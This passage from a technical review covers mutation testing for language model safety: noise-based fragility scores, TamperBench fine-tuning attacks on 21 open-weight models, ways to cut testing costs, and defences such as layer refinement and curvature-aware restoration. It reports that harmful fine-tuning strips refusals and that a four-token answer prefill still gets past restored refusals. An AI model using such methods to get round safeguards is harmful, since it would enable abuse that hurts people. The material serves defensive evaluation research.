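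A guarantee of practically zero means only that the theorem can't rule out that fine-tuning will destroy the model's safety. Chen and colleagues point out that normal fine-tuning doesn't follow the worst direction.

The guarantee covers only noisy copies, so a developer who wanted to benefit from it would have to add fresh noise to the weights before each answer. The developer can do this on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the noise out. Without noise, the model can be unsafe even if its noisy copies are safe on average.

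### Applying the real changes directly

A tester can tamper with the model directly, which avoids the question of whether noise resembles tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does this to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. Its nine methods include fine-tuning on harmless data, to represent accidental damage, and several kinds of fine-tuning on harmful data. One method changes the model's internal values while it runs, without changing its weights.

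For each model and method, a search program tried 40 combinations of training settings. The team then kept the most harmful resulting model that had lost no more than a tenth of the original's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which also scores how specific and convincing an answer is.

The limit on lost ability serves the same purpose as the check for broken mutants. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, the search sometimes selected models that counted as very harmful but had lost most of their ability. One model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

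With the limit in place, at least one method made every model much more harmful while largely preserving its abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, though by less. Training methods designed to make models resist tampering mostly failed, and some made the model much less capable. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar results.

These results limit what any fragility score could predict. Among the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst-case scores after tampering were nearly the same, so there was hardly any difference to predict. If a determined attacker has access to the weights, the best prediction is that the refusals will fail.

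Weaker changes leave more room for models to differ. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to a few training steps with a small share of harmful data, some defences noticeably reduced the damage once their settings were tuned. Fine-tuning on harmless data, which is what most people who adapt a model intend to do, should also reveal more differences between models than a full attack does.

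The nine methods don't include random noise, but the same 21 models would test VISAGE much better than two models can. A tester could measure each model's fragility under noise, fine-tune all of them on the same harmless data, and compare the fragility ranking with the ranking by safety damage. With 21 independent models, a correlation of about 0.43 would be statistically significant, but some of the 21 are variants of the same Llama model, so the real threshold would be higher. The tester should also check whether the noise score predicts the damage better than each model's attack success rate before fine-tuning, which takes far less compute to measure.

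## The cost of testing many mutants and how to reduce it

A basic fragility test takes little compute on a small model. Peng and colleagues tested three random directions, with 20 steps per direction and 80 requests per step, so each model generated 3 × 20 × 80 = 4,800 answers. Using all 520 AdvBench requests would have required 31,200 answers per model.

The table converts such totals into computing time and money, based on the following round, assumed figures. An answer averages 250 tokens. One graphics card costs $3 an hour to rent and generates 2,500 tokens a second with a seven-billion-weight model by processing many requests at once. A 700-billion-weight model needs 100 times as much computation per token. An agent's task takes 100 steps of 500 tokens each.

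| Test | Tokens written | Seven-billion-weight model | 700-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 answers | 1.2 million | 8 minutes, $0.40 | 13 card-hours, $40 |
| 31,200 answers | 7.8 million | 52 minutes, $2.60 | 87 card-hours, $260 |
| 200 mutants, 300 requests each | 15 million | 100 minutes, $5 | 167 card-hours, $500 |
| 200 mutants, 300 agent tasks each | 3 billion | 333 hours, $1,000 | 33,333 card-hours, $100,000 |

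Cost therefore doesn't justify testing only a few mutants on single requests. Agent tasks cost more than the last row shows, because it leaves out reading web pages and files at every step, judging the results and running a separate test computer for each task. An agent also has to take its steps in order, so if a task lasts an hour, 60,000 tasks take 60,000 computer-hours however fast the card is.

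Retraining is the slowest part of mutation testing for neural networks, and perturbing finished weights avoids it. Ahmed and colleagues cite a comparison on one small digit classifier, in which mutating the trained model took under 49 minutes and retraining every mutant took over 123 hours. A tester who uses trial fine-tuning runs as mutants would have to train each one.

### Classical remedies and what they give up

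Since the early days of mutation testing, software testers have looked for ways to reduce the computation it takes. *Where Does the Budget Go?* (Rostami, Sohn and Papadakis, 2026) uses a public collection of 1.76 million mutants of 1,692 C programs. The programs average only 36 lines each, but the mutation analysis behind the collection took 8,009 days of processor time.

The simplest remedy is to run a random sample of the mutants, an idea that *Evaluating Random Mutant Selection at Class-Level in Projects with Non-Adequate Test Suites* (2016) traces to the doctoral theses of Acree and Budd. On average, a random sample gives the same mutation score as the full set, with a larger margin of error. It is less useful for deciding which tests to write, because a mutant that nobody runs can't reveal a missing test. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) cites earlier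 experiments in which testers who sampled 10% of the mutants lost 26% of fault detection, and those who sampled 60% lost 6%.

Testers can also use selective mutation, which keeps only the most informative mutation operators. *An Experimental Determination of Sufficient Mutation Operators*, by Offutt, Lee and colleagues, supports the hypothesis that this is almost as strong as using every operator. The tester no longer checks for faults that only the omitted operators imitate.

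Testers can also drop mutants that others make redundant. On the ticket website, only tests with a customer older than 18 kill the mutant `age == 18`, and those tests also kill `age < 18` and `age <= 18`. *Mutant reduction evaluation* (2021) calls a mutant like `age == 18` a subsuming mutant. Similarly, `age > 18` makes `age != 18` redundant, so two of the five mutants are enough to show whether the tests kill all five.

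But dropping the other three changes the score. The original tests, at ages 17 and 30, killed four of the five mutants but kill only one of the remaining two, so their score falls from 80% to 50%. The tester also can't be sure which mutants are redundant without running them all, and then dropping them saves no work.

Some researchers therefore train a model to predict which mutants are worth running. Rostami and colleagues tested this approach, keeping only the top-ranked 2% or 5% of mutants. The highest-ranked mutants tended to come from the same few lines of code, and in about half of the small programs none of them was on the line with the real fault. On larger programs, this method sometimes revealed fewer faults than a random sample. Taking the top-ranked mutant from each line before taking a second from any line reduced the problem. A tester who perturbs one layer of a language model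 at a time could spread the mutants across layers in the same way.

Combining several changes in one mutant also reduces the number of runs, but one fault can hide another, and a kill doesn't show which change caused it. For single-layer noise, a tester could perturb four layers together and test them separately only if the combined copy loses its refusals. If two of 32 layers are fragile, this takes at most 16 tests instead of 32. The method assumes that noise in one layer doesn't cancel damage from noise in another.

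Weak mutation shortens each run by checking an intermediate value right after the altered code instead of waiting for the final output. Any difference from the original program's value counts as a kill. Suppose the ticket website also admits anyone with a parent's permission. For a customer aged 18 who has permission, the mutant `age > 18` gives the wrong value and is killed, but the site still admits the customer. Weak mutation can therefore make tests look better than they are. Offutt and Lee (1994), in *An empirical evaluation of weak mutation*, describe it as needing less computation but expected to be a weaker test.

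### Four methods for neural networks

*On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (Lyons and Ghanbari, 2025) tests two kinds of grouping. Neuron clustering groups neurons with similar weights and mutates each group as a whole, so there are fewer mutants to test. Mutant clustering mutates one neuron at a time and groups mutants with similar changes to nearby neurons. It then tests one random mutant from each group and assumes the same result for the rest.

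Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025), in *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, group mutants by behaviour and run the full test on only one mutant from each group. They first run every mutant on a tiny sample of the test data, usually one input per class, and record the probabilities it gives to each class. Fourier analysis breaks each series of probabilities into waves, and the sizes of the waves serve as the mutant's signature. Mutants with similar signatures go in the same group. When they grouped mutants by the raw probabilities instead, the average error was about 24 times as large.

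Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, used DeepCrime's operators, so every mutant needed retraining. They scored each mutant for how hard it was to kill and how closely its failures resembled those of a real fault. They kept a group of operator settings if at least a quarter of its mutants were at or above the median on both scores. On 24 faults they had not used to make the selection, it cut the number of mutants by more than half and modestly raised the share at or above both medians, from 22% to 27%.

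Ghanbari and colleagues' method saves computation without losing accuracy. If a mutant first differs from the original at layer 20, layers 1 to 19 produce the same outputs in both. Their program runs the original once, stores the output of layer 19 for every test input, and starts the mutant at layer 20. If *n* mutants share the same unchanged layers, those layers run once instead of *n* times. They proved that the results are identical, but warn that rounding on graphics cards can cause small differences.

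| Method | Tested on | Average saving | Average error in the mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron clustering (Lyons and Ghanbari) | 8 classifiers, up to 0.48 million weights | 69.8% of the time | 26.8%, with scores too high |
| Mutant clustering (Lyons and Ghanbari) | The same 8 | 35.3% of the time | 2.0% |
| Fourier clustering (Ghanbari and Tavakkol) | 10 classifiers, up to 7.9 million weights | 28.4% of the time | 0.7% |
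| Operator selection (*Quality-Driven Selective Mutation*) | 24 real faults | 55.6% of the mutants | Not reported |
| Stored computation (Ghanbari and colleagues) | 7 classifiers, up to 5.0 million weights | 44.5% of the time | None |

The errors are relative, so neuron clustering would turn a true score of 50% into about 63%. Mutating ten neurons together does more damage than mutating one, which leads to more kills. The 2.0% average error for mutant clustering makes the method look more accurate than it is, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

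Savings also vary between models and experiments. When Ghanbari and colleagues ran Fourier clustering on their own seven classifiers, it cut the time by 63.6%, with an error of 3.3%. Their own method cut the time by 76% on one image classifier but by less than 20% on two small text classifiers.

Ghanbari and Tavakkol also tested a random 75% of the mutants, which gave an average error of 8.5%. Most of that came from the two text classifiers, which had errors of 32% and 28%. The other eight models averaged 3.2%. Leaving out a random quarter of about 500 mutants should not produce an error of 32%, so something besides sampling probably went wrong with the text classifiers. I would not take the 8.5% as evidence against random sampling.

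### Which of these carry over to language models

Nobody seems to have tried any of these four methods on a safety-trained language model, and Ghanbari and colleagues leave large transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work. Storing computation doesn't help when noise is added to every weight, because the first layer has already changed and nothing can be reused. It works better for mutants that change a single layer. If a tester perturbs each layer of a 32-layer model in turn, on average nearly half of the layers come before the changed one, and their stored outputs can be reused.

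Even then, the saving applies mainly to processing the request. Once the mutant generates a token that the original didn't, the stored values no longer match the text, and the early layers must process every new token. Generating the answer takes most of the time, so the overall saving would be far below half.

Grouping mutants by their weights cannot work when the mutations are random noise. Random directions are nearly perpendicular, so mutants made with noise of the same size are all about equally far from one another and form no groups. Ghanbari and Tavakkol found that once each mutant changed several neurons, grouping by weights was slower than testing every mutant.

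Grouping by behaviour is more plausible, since a tester could compare the probabilities each copy assigns to its first answer token. But the image classifiers had thousands of test inputs, so testing a sample of ten took very little computation. With 80 requests, a sample large enough to be informative would be a substantial part of the test.

Operator selection could help choose which trial fine-tuning runs to use when testing a list of requests. It doesn't apply when there is only one noise operator at one strength.

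### Savings specific to language models

A tester can save disk space by storing only the random seed, noise level and method for each mutant, and remaking the mutant on demand. This works because the seed fixes the noise. Stored in full at 16 bits per weight, each mutant of a seven-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes, so 60 mutants take 840 gigabytes. At the same precision, 200 mutants of a 700-billion-weight model would take 280 terabytes.

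Subtracting the noise doesn't always restore the original weights, because of rounding. A weight much smaller than the noise permanently loses most of its digits when the two are added. These errors could build up over many mutants, so reloading the original weights each time is safer. The same seed can produce different noise on another type of GPU or with another software version, so the tester should record the GPU type and the software version.

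The largest saving for single requests comes from not generating the whole answer. A refusal usually begins with words such as "Sorry" or "I cannot", so a tester can run the model once on the request and check how much probability it gives to such openings. For a request of 50 tokens and an answer of 250, the model processes 50 tokens instead of 300. The saving in time is even larger, because the model can read a request all at once but has to write an answer one token at a time. If a mutant changes only one layer, the tester can also reuse stored results from the layers before it for the whole request.

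First-token scoring is a form of weak mutation because it checks an early sign of the result rather than the result itself. A model can begin with "Sure" and then decline, or apologise and then help. A mutant that writes nonsense also gives little probability to refusal openings, so first-token scoring doesn't separate broken copies from harmful ones. It also can't replace an agent test, where the damage may come at step 80.

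### Stopping early: a worked example

Many mutants can be tested without the full list of requests. *Evaluating Random Mutant Selection* cites earlier work by Sahinoglu and Spafford, who drew random mutants until the sample was statistically large enough instead of fixing its size in advance. The same approach works for choosing how many requests to give each mutant.

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests, and a copy counts as damaged if it gives harmful answers to at least 15% of a list of 300 requests, which is 45. The tester can stop at the 45th harmful answer, because the copy already counts as damaged, or at the 256th answer that isn't harmful, because the copy can no longer reach 45.

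This saves many answers on badly damaged copies but very few on sturdy ones. A copy that fulfils 60% of harmful requests reaches 45 fulfilled requests after about 75 attempts, while one that fulfils 10% needs about 284 attempts before testing can stop. For 60 copies of the first kind and 140 of the second, the total falls from 60,000 answers to about 44,000.

A sequential test saves much more by accepting a small risk of error. After every answer, the tester compares the assumption that the copy's harmful rate is 10%, like the original's, with the assumption that it is 20%. The tester keeps a score that starts at 1. A harmful answer is twice as likely under the second assumption, so it multiplies the score by 2. Any other answer multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or 8/9. The tester declares the copy damaged if the score reaches 19 and undamaged if it falls to 1/19, which limits each kind of error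 to about 5%.

Five harmful answers in a row are enough to declare a copy damaged, and 25 harmless answers in a row are enough to declare it undamaged. The table gives the approximate average number of requests.

| Copy's true harmful rate | Full list | Stop when the verdict is certain | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 284 | 75 |
| 20% | 300 | 225 | 65 |
| 60% | 300 | 75 | 9 |

The sequential test would need about 11,000 answers for the same 200 copies, which is over 80% fewer. On the agent tasks in the first table, that would cut the cost for the large model from $100,000 to about $18,000. Copies with a true rate near 15% take the longest to test, and their verdicts are nearly random, so the tester should set a maximum number of requests per copy and report any copy that reaches it as undetermined.

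The requests have to come in random order. If a list starts with all its questions about weapons, a copy that has lost only its refusals about fraud could pass before the tester reaches the fraud questions. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every answer and stopping at the first "significant" result would also be a mistake, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

### Which shortcuts distort a fragility score

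A shortcut that works well for grading tests can still distort a fragility score.

| Shortcut | Effect on the fragility score |
|---|---|
| Random sample of mutants | None on average, but a wider margin of error |
| Noise remade from seeds | None, if the tester reloads the original weights |
| Stored computation | None apart from rounding |
| Dropping redundant mutants | Too low, because only damaged copies can be redundant |
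| Keeping hard-to-kill mutants | Too low, because the worst-damaged copies go first |
| Combining changes | Too high, because each copy gets a larger change |
| One representative per group | Either direction, depending on which copy represents the group |
| Fewer requests | Too low, if damage requires a statistically significant rise |
| Only requests that the original barely refuses | Too high, because small changes tip them over |
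| First-token scoring | Too high if many copies are broken, too low if many apologise and then help |
| Stopping when the verdict is certain | None |
| Sequential test | Usually too high when most copies are undamaged |

The sequential test tends to overestimate fragility because undamaged copies outnumber damaged ones, which leaves more room for false alarms than for misses. With 140 undamaged copies, a 5% error rate would wrongly flag about seven, while the test would hardly ever miss any of the 60 copies that fulfil most requests. This would raise the fragility score from 30% to 33.5%. Early stopping also distorts averages such as VISAGE. If testing stops after a copy gives five harmful answers in a row, its measured rate is 100%, whatever its true rate.

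A tester can correct a shortcut's bias by running the full test on a random sample of the mutants. Suppose first-token scoring flags 70 of 200 mutants, or 35%. The tester collects full answers from 50 mutants chosen at random. First-token scoring flagged 18 of these, but the full test finds only 15 damaged, because four of the flags were false and first-token scoring missed one damaged mutant. First-token scoring therefore overestimated the damaged share of this sample by six percentage points, and the corrected fragility score for all 200 mutants is 35 − 6 = 29%.

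This takes 15,000 full answers instead of 60,000. The standard error is about 5.0 points, compared with 6.4 for the 50 mutants alone and 3.2 for full answers from all 200. For agent tasks, the shortcut could be a list of single requests, if the mutants that fail it are mostly the ones that also overstep limits on long tasks. If the two tests often disagree, the correction still removes the bias, but it would be better to use the whole budget on agent tasks with fewer mutants.

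## Using the results: better tests and sturdier training

On the ticket website, the programmer could see from the surviving mutant `age > 18` which test was missing and wrote one for a customer aged 18. A language model developer can likewise use missed mutants to find safety tests worth adding. The damaged mutants are also a reason to change how the model is trained.

### Writing prompts that expose missed damage

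In the example with 200 perturbed copies, the short list of requests missed 15 of the 60 damaged copies. The reference evaluation caught those 15, so the developer already has requests that these copies fulfil and the original model refuses. The simplest fix is to add a few of those requests to the short list. If nine of the 15 copies fulfil the same request for help with tax fraud, adding that one request raises the list's adequacy from 75% to 90%.

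The developer needs new requests to expose damage that the reference also misses. *DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) automated the equivalent step for two small networks, one that reads handwritten digits and one that estimates where an eye is looking. The program starts with inputs that the original network gets right and makes small random changes to them, such as moving one point on a digit's outline. It favours changed inputs that the original still gets right and that bring the mutants closest to a mistake, then repeats the process for many generations. It also rewards variety so that it doesn't keep finding the same input.

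The standard test sets killed nearly all the mutants, so Riccio and colleagues weakened them by removing the most revealing inputs. Of the 109 mutants that then survived, they set aside 80 as probably equivalent because even the training data didn't kill them.

| | Digit reader | Gaze estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score of the weakened tests | 2% | 29% |
| Score with the new inputs | 89% | 68% |
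| New inputs per mutant | 19 | 517 |
| Success rate on unseen mutants | 90% | 71% |

A search aimed at particular mutants ought to kill them, so the most important row is the last, which tests the inputs on unseen mutants. For each mutant, the researchers used only inputs generated for mutants from other operators, and these still killed the unseen mutant in 82% of all runs.

Some of the improvement came from harder inputs alone. A competing generator that did not use the mutants raised the digit score to 61% but the gaze score only to 33%.

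Nobody seems to have tried this on mutants of a safety-trained language model, and the method would need several changes. Another language model could vary the requests by rewording them or adding a story. The right answer to a harmful request is always a refusal, but a person would have to confirm that each new version is still harmful, as Moshood and colleagues did with their reworded requests.

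The search also needs a graded score, because a plain "refused" doesn't show how close a request came to working. The score could be the probability that the mutant gives to refusal openings, with a check of the full answer at the end. The mutants must still be able to write sensibly, or the search will find requests that produce nonsense. The search should also use several mutants with the same amount of noise. On the gaze estimator, searching with five copies of each mutant instead of one raised the final score from 40% to 68%.

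A search like this tends to find requests that the original model only just refuses. These requests are good for detecting damage but would inflate a fragility score, so the developer should keep them on a separate list. The developer also needs new mutants to measure the improved list, since its adequacy on the old ones is high by design.

### Refining the most sensitive layers

To make the model itself sturdier, rather than just test it better, Liu and colleagues first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then scored each layer by how much the loss on safety data rose when they added noise to that layer alone, plus a weighted figure for rounding its weights. Layers 12, 24, 29 and 31 scored highest.

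Finally, they took ten refinement steps that changed only those four layers. For each step they drew random directions *v*, measured the loss *f* a small distance β either way along each one, and calculated

$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

The weights then move slightly opposite to the average *g*, towards the side with the lower loss. Because the method measures the loss only on perturbed copies, it lowers the average loss around the weights, not just at one point. The ten steps took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the safety training, and used a third as much memory.

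The table gives attack success rates in per cent, before and after refinement. Both models have had the extra safety training.

| Change | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Phrase list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 → 7.0 | 5.7 → 5.7 | 7.3 → 7.7 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 → 9.0 | 8.3 → 7.3 | 13.7 → 10.0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 14.7 → 12.3 | 25.0 → 17.7 | 31.7 → 27.3 |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 12.0 → 10.7 | 10.7 → 9.7 | 14.7 → 15.6 |
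| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 15.3 → 13.7 | 14.2 → 12.4 | 16.7 → 15.7 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 21.1 → 19.9 | 26.0 → 23.7 | 26.4 → 23.3 |

Most of the gains are small. The average rate over the five perturbed versions, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, was 21.9% for the original model, 14.4% after ordinary safety training and 13.1% after refinement. Only one of the 15 comparisons on perturbed models passes a simple significance test, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 15. The significant comparison is a fall from 25.0% to 17.7%, as measured by Llama Guard, in a model perturbed by rounding. Rounding had also cut that model's task accuracy by 18%, so it counts as broken if models must keep at least 90% of the original's accuracy.

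The improvement under weight noise may not come from the refinement. Liu and colleagues also refined two other sets of layers, chosen by scores designed for pruning, and the HarmBench rate at σ = 2 was 10.7% in all three cases. They list bfloat16 as the storage format for these runs, and rounding to it might explain why the rate changed by the same amount whichever of the three sets they refined. When they refined every layer, the rates from all three judges at σ = 2 were identical to those before refinement.

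The choice of layers did matter for 4-bit weights. The HarmBench rate was 9.0% after refining the layers identified using noise and rounding, and 11.3% and 13.7% with the two pruning-based choices. Refining every layer gave a lower rate, 6.7%.

### Training with noise from the start

Chen and colleagues added noise much earlier, during pretraining. At each training step they perturbed the weights, computed the update from the perturbed copy and applied it to the unperturbed weights. They trained two 127-million-weight versions of GPT-2, one with noise of 0.01 on every weight and one without noise, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca's ordinary instructions.

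The noise-trained model started with a slightly higher loss on web text but forgot less during fine-tuning. Its loss rose from 2.97 to 3.37, while the other model's rose from 2.94 to 3.49. Results on multiple-choice tasks were mixed, and neither model changed much on several of them.

Neither model had any safety training, so the experiment can't show whether noise protects refusals. A seven-billion-weight model is about 55 times larger than the models tested. To use the method, a developer would also have to repeat the model's initial training, which is the most expensive stage. Chen and colleagues call their work preliminary and ask for larger studies. They also found that the noise-trained model learned new instructions almost as fast as the other model. This is good for ordinary users, but it suggests that such a model might learn harmful answers just as fast.

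### A defence scored by VISAGE

Other researchers repair a model after fine-tuning and use VISAGE to evaluate the repair. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) start with a model whose refusals have weakened. They adjust its weights to make harmful answers less likely, changing them most in directions where the loss on the user's task is nearly flat, so that the model keeps what it learned in fine-tuning.

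They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and two other defences, Vaccine and SaLoRA, on Qwen 2.5 7B. Vaccine perturbs a model's activations during safety training to prepare the model for later fine-tuning, and SaLoRA adds a fixed safety module. All four models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute and memory by training only a small set of added weights.

| Method | Harmful answers before perturbation | VISAGE |
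|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 1.5% | 56.1 |

The last two methods differ by only two points in the ordinary test but by 24 in VISAGE, so the unperturbed models' rates of harmful responses can't explain the VISAGE gap. The higher-scoring method also doesn't train on random noise, which makes its score more convincing. But Bach and colleagues give no VISAGE score for Qwen before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of its original sturdiness they restored.

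An attacker could still bypass the restored refusals of another model, Llama-3.1 8B, by supplying the first four tokens of the answer so that it didn't begin with a refusal. This attack succeeded on 63.0% of harmful requests after restoration, compared with 78.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.4% before any fine-tuning. It changes the input, so it doesn't test whether the restored refusals would survive more fine-tuning.

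### Training on the measure

Once developers train models to withstand random noise, a good noise score may no longer mean that a model is sturdy against fine-tuning. The damage from small noise depends on the total curvature. As a simplified example, suppose a model has a million directions with a curvature of 1 and one steep direction with a curvature of 10,000, for a total of 1,010,000. Halving the curvature of the million ordinary directions would almost halve the damage from noise, but an attacker who knew the steep direction could do as much harm as before. Flattening the steep direction completely would reduce the damage from noise by only about 1%.

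Chen and colleagues argue that a wider basin helps against both kinds of change. In the simplified model, this is eventually true. No direction has negative curvature at a minimum of the loss, so the curvature in any one direction can't exceed the total. Once training brings the total below 10,000, the steep direction must therefore have become flatter. A wider basin also extends their smoothing guarantee, but not nearly enough to cover an ordinary fine-tuning run.

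Their own experiments provide evidence on both sides. They trained more copies of the small GPT-2 model with two other methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, works out the training step there and applies it to the original weights. Continuous dropout adds random noise inside the network during training. The table gives the loss on web text, where lower is better. The noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.02, while fine-tuning moved the weights by a root mean square of only 0.00015.

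| Training method | No change | Random noise | Fine-tuned on other web text | Fine-tuned on mathematics | Fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 3.68 | 6.26 | 5.14 | 6.24 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.84 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| SAM, stronger setting | 3.08 | 3.32 | 3.59 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Continuous dropout, weaker setting | 3.06 | 3.25 | 8.08 | 6.68 | 8.71 |

Training with Gaussian noise made the model much more resistant to fine-tuning, which supports the argument for wider basins. But the model trained with dropout withstood noise better than the ordinary model did, yet held up much worse under fine-tuning. This result contradicts Chen and colleagues' conclusion that less damage from noise translates directly into less forgetting. SAM, which trains against the worst nearby change, did slightly better than Gaussian noise at this fine-tuning distance, but Gaussian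 noise did better at the longest distance tested.

Flattening the loss also helps against changes that an attacker chooses. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, studied models trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge. One round of fine-tuning on a few dozen examples of the forgotten material could restore the knowledge. The researchers added SAM to the unlearning stage and tried other ways of flattening the loss, including averaging it over Gaussian noise. These methods, especially SAM, consistently made relearning harder. Forgetting a subject is different from refusing to discuss it, so the result may not carry over to refusals.

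Flatness can also be a misleading target. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that image classifiers trained the ordinary way reached the flattest solutions but did worst on reliability tests. Some of the best models were trained with SAM and ended up in sharper regions.

A developer can train against more dangerous directions instead. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) proposes applying SAM's worst-case changes only to the weights that matter most for safety. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that safety falls much faster along harmful fine-tuning directions than along the line from the base model to its safety-trained version, so they penalise any movement away from that line during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, of which up to 20% were harmful,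 the penalty cut the average share of harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.1% without lowering accuracy on the task. An attacker can fine-tune without the penalty, so it protects only people who use it.

A developer can check whether a defence works only against the kinds of weight change used to develop it by holding back one kind for testing, much as Riccio and colleagues held back a mutation operator. For example, a model trained against noise should be tested with trial fine-tuning runs on data that played no part in its training. Liu and colleagues tested their refined models on noise and quantisation, the same kinds of change they had used to choose the layers, so their results don't show whether the improvement extends to other kinds.
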